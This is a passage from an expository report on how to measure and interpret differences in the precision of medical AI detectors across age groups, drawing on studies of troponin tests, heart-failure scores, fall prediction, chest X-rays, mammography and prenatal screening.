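*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the problem affects every common summary it examined, including the ratio of highest to lowest and the average distance from the mean. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all the summaries overstated the true differences. The paper warns that developers may then sacrifice accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist. The largest gap also tends to appear where the evidence is weakest. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two types of clinical model across 156 subgroups, only 57 of which were large enough for a reliable comparison. The largest estimated difference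 was in a subgroup with substantial uncertainty.

Bootstrapping further inflates the apparent variance between groups, because the measured precisions already contain chance variation and resampling adds more. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, none of the 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for this variance contained the true value of zero.

The expected variance of the measured results is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error, so Lum and colleagues estimate the second part and subtract it. In the diabetes table, the variance between the three precisions is 0.0060 and the average squared standard error is 0.0167, so chance alone would typically produce a larger spread than the one observed. The corrected estimate is negative, which by convention counts as zero. For a confidence interval, they subtract enough to cover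 both rounds of chance, and in their simulations these intervals contained the true value 93 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. They also tested the method on US census records with eight age bands, the smallest of which held 0.1 per cent of the test data. The ordinary interval indicated a clear difference in sensitivity by age, but the corrected interval included zero.

A variance does not show which age group has lower precision, however, and that is usually what people want to know. The simplest way to avoid a bias towards larger gaps is to choose two age bands in advance, such as under 30 and 60 or over, and report the signed difference in precision between them. Chance is then as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it.

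### Pooling across ages

Sometimes an evaluator needs an estimate for every band, including the small ones. Partial pooling moves each band's result towards the overall result, and moves it further when the band has fewer flagged people:

pooled estimate = overall PPV + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (band's PPV − overall PPV)

Here σ is the standard error in that band and τ is the true spread between bands, estimated from the data. Suppose the overall precision is 65 per cent, τ is 10 points and one band has a measured precision of 90 per cent. The pooled estimate for that band is 73 per cent if the measurement comes from ten alerts and 87 per cent if it comes from 200.

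This version has a weakness when the bands are ages. It treats them as interchangeable, although evaluators have good reason to expect precision to rise with prevalence. Pulling a small band of young people towards the overall average would hide part of a real gap. A better approach is to use each flagged person's exact age in a logistic regression:

ln(PPV/(1 − PPV)) = a + b × age

The log-odds scale matches the odds form of Bayes' rule given earlier. If 25 and 70 are typical ages in the watch's two groups, a straight line on this scale through their precisions of 47 and 81 per cent implies that the odds of a correct alert rise by 43 per cent per decade. It also implies that an alert for a 45-year-old is correct 64 per cent of the time. The regression uses every alert and avoids artificial jumps at the edges of age bands. If precision falls again among the very old, a straight line will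 miss the fall, but a curve can capture it if the detector flagged enough very old people.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to age combined with sex and ethnicity. It tests a model that predicts which patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 5,000 patients in the evaluation sample, 2,689 were women. 620 of these women were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. The hospital in the paper's scenario refers a fifth of its patients to extra care, so the model would flag about one of the six. With one patient flagged, precision for the group would be either 0 or 100 per cent.

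Their regression gives each age band, sex and ethnic group its own effect, and adds an effect for a combination of these only if the data support it strongly enough. It estimated PPV and five other measures much more accurately than calculating them separately for each subgroup, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Simpler partial pooling did about as well overall. The regression's intervals were also up to 20 per cent narrower than the standard ones, and still contained the true value at least as often as they should.

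Pooling reduces average error but adds some bias to each group's estimate. A small group for whom the detector performs badly will look closer to average than it is, so evaluators should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

### Many groups, many comparisons

Dividing people by age, sex and ethnicity also makes a false finding more likely. If a detector is equally precise for everyone and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant is 64 per cent. The standard protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each subgroup with all other patients.

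With 20 comparisons, the correction raises the sample needed to detect a gap between 70 and 80 per cent precision from 291 to about 550 flagged people per group. A single main comparison by age avoids this increase, and evaluators can use new data to check any striking gap in a combined group such as older women.

They can also test whether precision in a combined group, such as young women, is lower than the separate effects of age and sex would predict. If precision is low for young people and low for women, it will probably be low for young women too, and that gap need not have a separate cause. Herlihy and colleagues test this by comparing a regression that contains only the separate effects of each trait with one that also contains their combinations. If adding the combinations doesn't improve the fit, there is no evidence of an extra problem for young women, though the test could easily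 miss one when few of them are flagged.

### The 0.80 to 1.25 rule

Some researchers don't calculate an interval and instead call a detector fair if the ratio between two groups' results lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, applied this rule to a language model that read 859 discharge summaries at a Sydney hospital. The model flagged 108 patients under 52, of whom 107 did inject drugs, and 15 older patients, all correctly. The PPV ratio was 0.991, well within the range. But the model missed 13 of the 28 older patients who injected drugs, compared with 14 of 121 younger ones, so the sensitivity ratio was 0.606, well below the range.

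The study gives a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000 for the older group's precision, because resampling 15 correct flags always produces 15 correct flags. The Wilson interval is 80 to 100 per cent, so the true precision among older patients could be well below the younger group's 99 per cent.

A ratio also depends on whether it counts successes or failures. Precisions of 80 and 96 per cent have a ratio of 0.83 and pass, yet the share of flags that are false alarms is five times as high in one group as in the other. In the Sydney study, the column for demographic parity should compare the shares of patients flagged, but it matches the shares not flagged, 76 and 96 per cent, which have a ratio of 0.78. The shares flagged, 24 and 4 per cent, have a ratio of 0.15.

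The 0.80 limit, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from American guidance on hiring and has no medical basis. Matos and colleagues point out that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture even what US disparate impact law requires. A limit based on the harms of a false alarm, with an interval around the estimate, would be much easier to defend.

### "No significant difference"

A non-significant difference does not show that the detector works equally well at all ages, though people often report it that way. This mistake is most likely in small studies. In the example of 7 correct alerts out of 13 and 19 out of 23, the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of 56 points. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a real 15-point disadvantage showed up in about 9 per cent of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95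 per cent when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such subgroups unresolved and publishing their counts, their intervals and the smallest gap the study could have detected.

Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in the rate of missed cases across subgroups, but concluded that their samples were too small to be sure that none existed.

To show that two precisions are nearly equal, an evaluator must choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and check that the whole interval for the gap falls within it. This takes a large sample. If true precision is 80 per cent in both groups, the study needs about 1,350 flagged people in each for an 80 per cent chance of success. The evaluator should also name the interval method in advance, because the choice can affect the result. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* reanalysed antibiotic trials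 designed to show that one treatment was not much worse than another, and found that 170 of 216 comparisons succeeded with the Wald interval and 165 with Newcombe's.

### Precision–recall area

Comparing areas under the precision–recall curve does not require choosing a threshold, but the area depends on prevalence. A detector that guessed at random would have an area of about 0.14 for people under 30 and 0.45 for people aged 60 or over.

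Developers can also create a gap by using the area under the precision–recall curve to choose between versions of a detector. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting a mistake among people with high scores raises this area more than correcting one among people with low scores, while both corrections raise AUROC equally. High scores are more common in the group with more disease, so choosing by precision–recall area tends to favour that group.

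They tested this in a simulation with two groups whose prevalences were 5 and 1 per cent. At each step they made up to 15 small random changes to the scores and kept the best version. When they chose by AUROC, discrimination improved in both groups. When they chose by the area under the precision–recall curve, discrimination improved in the high-prevalence group but got worse in the low-prevalence group.

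The theorem about groups concerns the extreme case in which prevalence in one group approaches zero, and the accompanying results on four real datasets were mixed where prevalences were similar. Undiagnosed hypertension is about three times as common in the older group as in the younger, so the effect on a smartwatch alert might be modest. Developers can avoid the risk by using AUROC within each age band to choose between versions, then measuring PPV at the threshold they intend to use.

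## Precision gaps that studies have found between younger and older patients

If a detector had the same error rates in every age group, it would be more precise in groups where the disease is more common, as in the estimates for the smartwatch alert. Studies that measure precision by age group have found gaps in both directions. In some, flags are less likely to be correct for older patients, even though they have the disease far more often.

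### The troponin test for heart attacks

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Guidelines recommend treating a level above the 99th percentile of healthy people as a sign of a possible heart attack. Newer machine-learning scores are designed to improve on this standard threshold.

*Influence of age on the diagnosis of myocardial infarction* (Lowry, Doudesis and colleagues, 2022) tested the threshold on 46,435 consecutive patients with a suspected heart attack who came to ten Scottish hospitals between 2013 and 2016. Two doctors independently reviewed the records of every patient whose troponin was above the threshold and decided whether the patient had had a heart attack. A third doctor settled disagreements.

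| | Under 50 | 50 to 74 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,379 | 22,380 | 11,676 |
| Prevalence of heart attack | 3.5% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| Flagged by the first blood test | 549 | 2,977 | 3,411 |
| Flagged and had a heart attack | 346 | 2,088 | 1,758 |
| PPV (95% confidence interval) | 63.0% (59.1 to 67.1) | 70.1% (68.5 to 71.8) | 51.6% (49.8 to 53.2) |
| Sensitivity | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
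| Specificity | 98.3% | 95.5% | 82.6% |

Precision is 19 points lower for patients aged 75 or over than for those aged 50 to 74, with an interval of 16 to 21 points calculated from these counts. Sensitivity hardly changes with age, so the test comes close to satisfying equal opportunity. Older patients are worse off because they get more false alarms. Among patients without a heart attack, the test flags about one in six older patients, compared with one in 59 patients under 50.

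Heart attacks were five times as common in the oldest band as in the youngest, the under-50s. If both bands had had the under-50s' error rates, precision would have been higher in the oldest band, at 91 per cent. But the oldest patients' false positive rate was ten times as high, so their precision was lower.

An evaluator who used only two age bands could have missed most of this. With a boundary at 50, precision would be 63 per cent for younger patients and 60 per cent for everyone older, a difference that chance could easily explain. The low precision after 75 would be averaged with the high precision between 50 and 74.

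The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a heart attack. In a type 1 heart attack, a clot forms on a diseased artery wall. In type 2, another illness leaves the heart muscle short of oxygen. The table includes both types. If only type 1 counts, precision for patients aged 75 or over falls to 36.8 per cent. That may be the more relevant figure when a flag leads directly to anti-clotting drugs, which, according to Lowry and colleagues, are not indicated for type 2 and may do harm.

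Precision also depends on patients' symptoms. It was 70.4 per cent among patients aged 75 or over who came in with chest pain. Older patients more often arrive without chest pain. Among patients whose main symptom was recorded, 70 per cent of the oldest age group had chest pain, compared with 92 per cent of those under 50.

The sensitivity figures are less reliable than the precision figures. A missed case is a patient whose first troponin result was below the threshold and whose later result was above it, so doctors could find missed cases only by repeating the test. They repeated it within 24 hours for 55 per cent of the oldest patients but only 35 per cent of the youngest. Some missed heart attacks among younger patients may therefore have gone uncounted. This doesn't affect the precision figures, because every flagged patient had a full review.

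The gap in precision was similar at a stricter threshold. European guidelines suggest 64 nanograms per litre as the level at which a single test result indicates that a heart attack is very likely. At that threshold, precision was 67 per cent for patients under 50, 76 per cent for those aged 50 to 74 and 61 per cent for those aged 75 or over. The test detected only half of the heart attacks in the oldest group at this threshold.

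### Machine-learning scores for heart attacks

*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (2023) introduced CoDE-ACS, which combines troponin with age, sex, symptoms, kidney function and other data into a score from 0 to 100. A score below 3 means a heart attack is unlikely, and a score of 61 or more means it is probable. Patients with scores in between need further tests.

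The researchers developed the score with data from Scottish hospitals. Among 6,239 patients with raised troponin on arrival, the guideline threshold had a PPV of 49.4 per cent. This is lower than the 60.4 per cent that Lowry and colleagues found across all ages, largely because the 2023 paper didn't count type 2 heart attacks. PPV was lower in patients over 65 than in younger ones, and also lower in women and in people with heart disease or poor kidney function.

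Within the same group, a score of 61 or more had a PPV of 80.1 per cent, and the paper describes its performance as consistent across subgroups. However, 981 of the 3,085 patients with a heart attack scored below 61. On the score alone, they would be neither sent home nor singled out for immediate treatment.

The researchers then tested CoDE-ACS on 10,286 patients from seven other cohorts. Its precision was 75.5 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for the troponin threshold. It flagged 794 of the 1,299 patients with a heart attack, whereas the threshold flagged 1,032, so part of the gain in precision came from flagging fewer people. The paper reports some variation by age and sex in these cohorts, with a precision of 78.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. A model can have unequal precision across a characteristic even when it takes that characteristic as an input.

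In a separate American cohort, where only 4 per cent of patients had a heart attack, precision was 61.5 per cent for CoDE-ACS and 15.3 per cent for the troponin threshold. CoDE-ACS flagged 39 of the 1,571 patients, and 24 of them had a heart attack. The published confidence interval, 59.1 to 63.9 per cent, is much too narrow for 39 patients. It matches the interval for a sample of 1,571, so the researchers seem to have used the whole cohort as the denominator. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 39 is 46 to 75 per cent.

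Two later studies appear to make the same mistake. *Machine learning for myocardial infarction compared to guideline recommended diagnostic pathways* (Boeddinghaus, Doudesis and colleagues, 2024) tested CoDE-ACS on 4,105 patients in five countries, using a second blood sample taken one or two hours after the first. Precision was 64.9 per cent at one hour and 68.8 per cent at two, about three points better than the matching European guideline pathways. The published interval at one hour is 63.5 to 66.4 per cent, but an interval based on the roughly 780 patients the score flagged would be about 61 to 68 per cent. The three-point gain is therefore less certain than the published interval implies, and gaps between age bands would be less certain still, because each band contains only some of the flagged patients.

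In the other study, *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) built an open-access score called FAST-NSTEMI and tested it on patients at a hospital in Heidelberg. Its precision with two blood samples was 62.9 per cent, below the 68.4 per cent of the European guideline pathway. Of the 291 patients it flagged, 183 had a heart attack, so the confidence interval should be about 57 to 68 per cent, not the published 60.7 to 65.1. In the development cohorts, the score was worse at distinguishing patients with a heart attack from those without one in the over-65s than in younger patients. That is a warning sign for precision in older patients, but it doesn't determine which age group has the higher precision.

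The myocardial-ischaemic-injury-index (MI3), a simpler forerunner of CoDE-ACS, uses only age, sex and two troponin measurements. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of the myocardial-ischaemic-injury-index machine learning algorithm*, tested it on 20,761 patients from the Scottish trial. At a threshold of 49.7, its precision was 70.4 per cent overall, but precision and specificity varied substantially between subgroups. MI3 also discriminated better in patients under 65 than in older ones.

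The largest difference they highlight is between patients with chest pain, for whom precision was 80.3 per cent, and those with another main symptom, for whom it was 34.6 per cent. A difference of that size can create an age gap on its own. Lowry and colleagues found that 92 per cent of their younger patients and 70 per cent of their older patients had chest pain. If the same shares applied to flagged patients, precision would be about 77 per cent for the younger group and 67 per cent for the older group. MI3 doesn't take the patient's symptoms as an input, so it can't correct for this.

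MI3 performed consistently across subgroups at the lower threshold, which is used to rule out a heart attack. A manufacturer could truthfully describe such a tool as reliable at every age based on its negative results, even if its positive results are much less reliable for some patients.

### Heart failure

The gap is reversed in heart failure. Doctors test for the condition by measuring NT-proBNP, a fragment of a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Levels rise with age, so guidelines already use three thresholds for a positive result: 450 picograms per millilitre for patients under 50, 900 for those aged 50 to 75 and 1,800 for those over 75.

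*Machine learning to optimize the diagnostic performance of natriuretic peptides* (Perez Vicencio, Doudesis and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 10,369 patients with suspected acute heart failure from 14 studies. It compared the guideline thresholds with CoDE-HF, a machine-learning score that combines NT-proBNP with age, kidney function, heart rate and other measurements. Heart failure affected 16 per cent of patients under 50 and 58 per cent of those aged 80 or over.

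| | Under 50 | 80 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline thresholds: PPV | 62.0% (56.2 to 67.5) | 79.6% (70.7 to 86.3) |
| Guideline thresholds: specificity | 87.8% | 68.1% |
| CoDE-HF: PPV | 82.0% (75.0 to 87.4) | 83.4% (75.2 to 89.2) |
| CoDE-HF: specificity | 97.9% | 80.8% |

With the guideline thresholds, precision is about 18 percentage points lower for patients under 50 than for those over 80, so a positive result is less reliable in the younger group. But among patients without heart failure, the younger group is much less likely to get a false positive.

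CoDE-HF comes close to predictive parity, with precision between 81 and 84 per cent in all five of the study's age bands. Its error rates differ widely between the bands, as Chouldechova's equation implies they must when prevalence differs this much. The false positive rate is 2.1 per cent for patients under 50 and 19.2 per cent for those aged 80 or over.

The published figures also imply that sensitivity differed by age. CoDE-HF put 11.2 per cent of patients under 50 in its high-probability group, and 82 per cent of those had heart failure. These correctly flagged patients made up about 9 per cent of all patients under 50 and 57 per cent of those with heart failure. The same calculation gives about 76 per cent sensitivity for patients aged 80 or over. With the guideline thresholds, sensitivity was about 92 per cent for patients under 50 and 86 per cent for the oldest group. These figures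 are rough because the researchers pooled each measure separately across studies, but they suggest that CoDE-HF achieved equal precision partly by flagging far fewer of the younger patients who had heart failure.

CoDE-HF placed 17 per cent of patients under 50 between its low and high thresholds, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 80 or over. These patients get no clear answer and need more tests. Precision doesn't measure this difference, which may matter more to an 80-year-old in an emergency department than a difference of one or two percentage points in PPV.

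The evidence for parity is also weaker than the close match suggests. For the 1.4-point gap, the square-and-add method gives an interval of about −8 to 10 points. The researchers had developed CoDE-HF from the same collection of studies, so it may look more consistent here than it would elsewhere, and they say their findings need validation.

### Falls in hospital

The fall-prediction model that Nanevski and colleagues tested at a German university hospital seems to have lower precision for older patients. The share of wrong flags was about 1.45 times as high at ages 80 to 90 as at 30 to 40, even though falls were 15 times as common in the older group (3.04 per cent against 0.20 per cent).

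A ratio alone doesn't give either group's precision, but another of the study's ratios sets a minimum for both. The share of flags that were wrong was twice as high for patients aged 110 to 120 as for those aged 30 to 40. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so at most about half of the flags in the 30-to-40 group were wrong. Precision was therefore at least about 50 per cent for patients aged 30 to 40 and at least about 27 per cent for those aged 80 to 90, and the gap between them was at most about 23 points. These figures are approximate because the ratios are medians from five rounds of testing.

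The model also missed a smaller share of the older patients who fell (about 0.83 times the younger group's share), so older patients were more likely to get both help they needed and precautions they didn't. This is a reasonable trade-off for them if the precautions are cheap and harmless, but it is less attractive if nurses respond to a flag by discouraging patients from getting out of bed.

Fall prevention makes the precision figures hard to interpret. Both hospitals already assessed patients for fall risk and took measures to protect them. If the model correctly flagged a patient and nurses then prevented the fall, the patient counts as a false alarm. If nurses did more to protect older patients, measured precision would be lowered more in that group.

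At the second hospital, which treats only geriatric patients, the share of wrong flags was similar in all age groups from 60 to 100. The study reports unfairness only for patients aged 100 to 110. That group had only 12 patients, three of whom fell, so the finding is almost no evidence of unfairness.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Much of the debate about age bias in medical AI concerns missed disease rather than precision. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays. The models could label an X-ray "no finding", meaning that it looked healthy. The underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model gave this label to patients who did have a finding, was higher for patients under 20 than for older ones. It was also higher for women, Black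 patients and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes.

Underdiagnosis is the false negative rate, in the terms used for the hypertension alert, so this is a failure of equal opportunity. It doesn't show which age group's positive results were more reliable. The researchers also found that groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have fewer false alarms. That would raise precision in young patients, but their lower rate of disease would reduce it.

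Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (2022). They noted that the test images came from the same collections as the training images and had the same faults. If the labels were wrong more often for one group, a model could seem to underdiagnose that group because of the label errors, or seem fair even though it had learned them. They argued that nobody could tell how much of the disparity came from the model unless they knew how the data were biased.

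The objection is sound about causes, but it doesn't show that the young patients' X-rays were read correctly, so a hospital considering such a model would still have reason to check. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, so the best check would be to test the model on images that radiologists had re-examined.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from images and their accompanying text without separate disease labels. The models missed disease in groups such as women and Black patients more often than radiologists did. This suggests that faulty training labels explain underdiagnosis less completely than previously thought. But the finding again concerns missed cases, so a hospital could not use it to judge how far to trust a positive result in a 19-year-old.

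### Breast screening

Large recent trials of AI in breast screening show that it can raise overall precision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) compared mammogram readings with and without AI support for 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 in Germany. Among women recalled for further tests, 17.9 per cent had cancer when radiologists used AI, compared with 14.9 per cent when they didn't. Radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

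Both percentages cover women across a 20-year age range, so an overall improvement of three points could reflect a larger improvement at one end of the range and none at the other.

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random, which makes its comparison more reliable. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, examined cancers found between screening rounds. AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, and according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), the result was consistent across age groups. This is good evidence that AI support improves detection for both older and younger women, but it doesn't show whether precision differs between them, because equal gains in sensitivity are compatible with very different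 rates of cancer among the women recalled.

*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies* (Nguyen et al., 2024) compared a commercial AI system's false alarms by age, using three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women without cancer. Relative to the odds for women aged 51 to 60, the odds of a false alarm were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 and 0.6 times as high for women aged 41 to 50.

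Every woman in the study was healthy, so there were no true positives and precision can't be meaningfully calculated. If the system detects cancer equally well at both ages, its precision is lower for women in their seventies only if cancer is less than about twice as common among them as among women in their fifties. The study shows that healthy older women are more likely to be falsely flagged, but not that a flagged older woman is less likely to have cancer than a flagged younger one.

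### An admission score and a prenatal test

Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It covers about 80 per cent of the population, and family doctors use it to identify patients who may need extra care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics in Scotland* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) compared the score's performance across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and location. The paper found that the score was well calibrated in these groups, but that its false positive and false negative rates varied widely between them.

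One would expect this pattern from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues when admission rates differ. Good calibration is reassuring for a doctor who reads the score as a probability, whatever the patient's age. But if a practice contacts everyone above a fixed score, its list can still be more accurate for one age group than another.

Prenatal screening is a useful example for explaining such a gap. The test examines fragments of placental DNA in a pregnant woman's blood to look for conditions such as Down's syndrome, which becomes more common as mothers get older. In round numbers close to the real ones, the test has 99 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity for Down's syndrome, which affects 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 25 and 1 in 100 at age 40. At those rates, about 50 per cent of positive results are correct at age 25 and about 91 per cent at age 40.

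The 41-point gap is larger than the smartwatch's 34-point gap, although the DNA test is much more accurate. When a condition is this rare, one false alarm per 1,000 healthy pregnancies is enough to produce as many false positives as true positives.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended in 2016 that laboratories state the PPV for each condition, and many laboratories now calculate it from the woman's age. Genetic counsellors can also use an online calculator. A 25-year-old with a positive result can thus learn that the chance her fetus has the condition is about 50% before she decides whether to have an invasive test to confirm it. Nobody proposes to achieve parity by making the test worse for 40-year-olds.

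### How often studies report precision by age

The clearest results, with the estimates for falls and prenatal screening, are below.

| Detector | Ages compared | PPV, younger | PPV, older | Who has the less reliable flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin, guideline threshold | 50 to 74 and 75 or over | 70% | 52% | Older patients |
| Troponin, 64 ng/L threshold | 50 to 74 and 75 or over | 76% | 61% | Older patients |
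| NT-proBNP, guideline thresholds | Under 50 and 80 or over | 62% | 80% | Younger patients |
| CoDE-HF score | Under 50 and 80 or over | 82% | 83% | Neither, within wide margins |
| Fall-risk model | 30 to 40 and 80 to 90 | At least about 50% | At most about 23 points lower | Probably older patients |
| Prenatal DNA test (calculated) | 25 and 40 | 50% | 91% | Younger women |

Only the troponin rows include all four counts for each age band, so they are the only ones a hospital could easily recalculate for its own patients. MI3 and CoDE-ACS also have results by age, but the MI3 figures are in an appendix and the CoDE-ACS figures are in charts, so readers of the main text learn that precision varies but not by how much.

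There seems to be no survey of how many evaluations report PPV by age. The closest figure comes from the review of commercial radiology AI mentioned earlier, in which 14 per cent of validation studies gave both demographic details and results by subgroup. The share that gave PPV by age is probably smaller, because a study that gave only AUROC for men and women would count as giving results by subgroup.

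## Finding the cause of a gap

An evaluator needs to know what causes a precision gap before recommending a remedy. The prenatal test's gap comes from differences in prevalence between age groups, and a laboratory can deal with it by telling each woman the PPV for her age. The troponin test's gap comes from extra false alarms among patients aged 75 or over, which is a reason to look for a better test.

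The table lists the usual causes and their signs. Several causes can operate at once. A calibration curve, drawn here for each age group, plots the share of people who are ill at each level of the score. The checks take more work further down the table. The first needs only sensitivity and specificity by age, while the last may require doctors to re-examine patients or scans.

| Cause | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration curves by age |
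|---|---|---|
| Different prevalence alone | Equal in both groups | A score that takes no account of age understates risk in the group with more disease |
| Risk spread differently above the threshold | Usually unequal | Accurate in both groups |
| Score miscalibrated for one group | One higher and the other lower, with similar AUROC | Wrong in one group |
| Disease or its mimics look different | One or both worse in one group, often with lower AUROC | Can be accurate in both groups |
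| Too little training data for one group | Both tend to be worse, and they change when developers retrain the model | Often erratic, with predictions that are too extreme |
| Faulty labels | Missed diagnoses lower measured specificity and may leave sensitivity unchanged | Too few recorded cases at every score, unless the model learned from equally faulty labels |

### Recalculating precision at a common prevalence

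To remove the effect of prevalence, an evaluator recalculates each group's precision with Bayes' rule, using the same prevalence for both groups but each group's own sensitivity and specificity. If the gap disappears, prevalence was the whole cause. Any gap that remains comes from differences in sensitivity or specificity.

For the hypertension alert, the published 34-point gap would disappear, but only because the researchers assumed equal error rates at all ages. PMDA's figures suggest that the rates differ by age. Sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.68 times that in older people (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.84), and specificity was 1.09 times as high (1.04 to 1.15). Any calculation has to assume the rates behind these ratios. The ratios would fit a sensitivity of 34 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent in the younger group, with 50 and 86 per cent in the older group.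 These rates would also fit the study's overall results if about 29 per cent of participants were 60 or over, which is close to what Apple's published age bands suggest.

The table shows the PPV that each pair of rates would give at three levels of prevalence: among Americans under 30, in Apple's study, and among Americans aged 60 or over.

| | 14% prevalence | 31% prevalence | 45% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
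| Younger group's error rates | 48% | 72% | 82% |
| Older group's error rates | 37% | 62% | 75% |

Among wearers, alerts would be 48 per cent precise for the young and 75 per cent precise for the old, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. The gap is smaller than 34 points because the watch raises more false alarms among older people. At the study's prevalence of 31 per cent, the younger group's alerts are instead about 10 points more precise. On these assumptions, the difference in prevalence more than accounts for the gap, and the difference in error rates partly offsets its effect.

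The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Raising prevalence from 14 to 45 per cent adds 34 points with the younger group's error rates and 38 with the older group's. Switching from the younger group's error rates to the older group's subtracts 11 points at the lower prevalence and 8 at the higher. The averages are +36 points for prevalence and −9.5 for error rates, which add up to 26.5. Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split pay gaps. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares it with methods for explaining gaps in model performance.

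With odds, the measured effects of prevalence and the likelihood ratio don't depend on which is changed first. The odds that an alert is correct are 3.2 times as high for the older group as for the younger group. The older group's prevalence odds are 5.0 times as high and its likelihood ratio is 0.63 times as high, and multiplying these two figures gives 3.2.

These results are only illustrative. The ratios are covariate-adjusted, so they don't describe young and old wearers as they actually are. The calculation also applies a ratio for everyone under 60 to people under 30. The ratios are also imprecise. Setting each to one end or the other of its confidence interval, with the overall rates unchanged, gives a gap of anywhere from about 13 to 40 points. In the most extreme of these cases, the older group's alerts would be more precise even at a common prevalence.

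### One threshold, two precisions

As Chouldechova notes, even a calibrated score can have a precision gap, because PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold. The threshold fixes only the risk of people who were barely flagged. This problem is called infra-marginality, and researchers first studied it in tests for discrimination.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Police officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. Searches then succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone, even though the lower success rate suggests that they search black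 drivers on weaker evidence.

The same thing can happen in medicine even if the disease is equally common in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and a detector estimates every person's risk correctly and flags everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 500 people at 5% risk | 800 people at 5% risk |
| Above the threshold | 500 people at 35% risk | 200 people at 80% risk |
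| Ill people in the whole group | 25 + 175 = 200 | 40 + 160 = 200 |
| PPV | 35% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 80% |
| Specificity | 59% | 95% |

Prevalence is 20 per cent in both groups, so recalculating at a common prevalence would leave the 45-point gap unchanged. This shows that the error rates differ. The calibration curves would show that the score doesn't overstate young people's risk, which an evaluator might otherwise conclude. The detector has less information about younger people, so it gives many of them middling risk scores. A better sensor might fix this weakness, but recalibrating the score would not.

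Someone who compares both precision and the share flagged can even misidentify which group faces the lower threshold. In both of the situations that Simoiu and colleagues construct, police search 71 per cent of one group, with a success rate of 39 per cent, and 64 per cent of another, with a success rate of 44 per cent. The group that police search more often faces a lower threshold in the first situation (30 per cent against 35) but a higher one in the second (30 per cent against 25).

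Police officers don't record their estimate of each driver's risk, so the researchers had to infer the thresholds by applying a statistical model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Evaluators of a medical classifier usually have the scores, so they can compare the share of patients who are ill at each age among those who scored just above the threshold. If the shares are equal, and the calibration curves also match at higher scores, the remaining gap comes from how risk is spread among flagged patients.

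### When the score is wrong for one age group

Suppose instead that, among patients with scores between 20 and 25 per cent, 22 per cent of the younger ones are ill but 12 per cent of the older ones are. The score overstates older patients' risk, which in effect gives them a lower threshold. More of them, both ill and healthy, score above the threshold, so sensitivity rises, specificity falls and precision usually falls too. AUROC can stay the same, because the score may still rank older patients correctly among themselves.

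Groups can also have similar AUROC but different error rates because of the make-up of the test set. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, examined this with two large collections of chest X-rays. They set one threshold per model to give an overall false positive rate of 20 per cent. For the label "no finding", AUROC was similar across racial groups, but in one collection the false positive rate for Black patients was 5 percentage points above the target.

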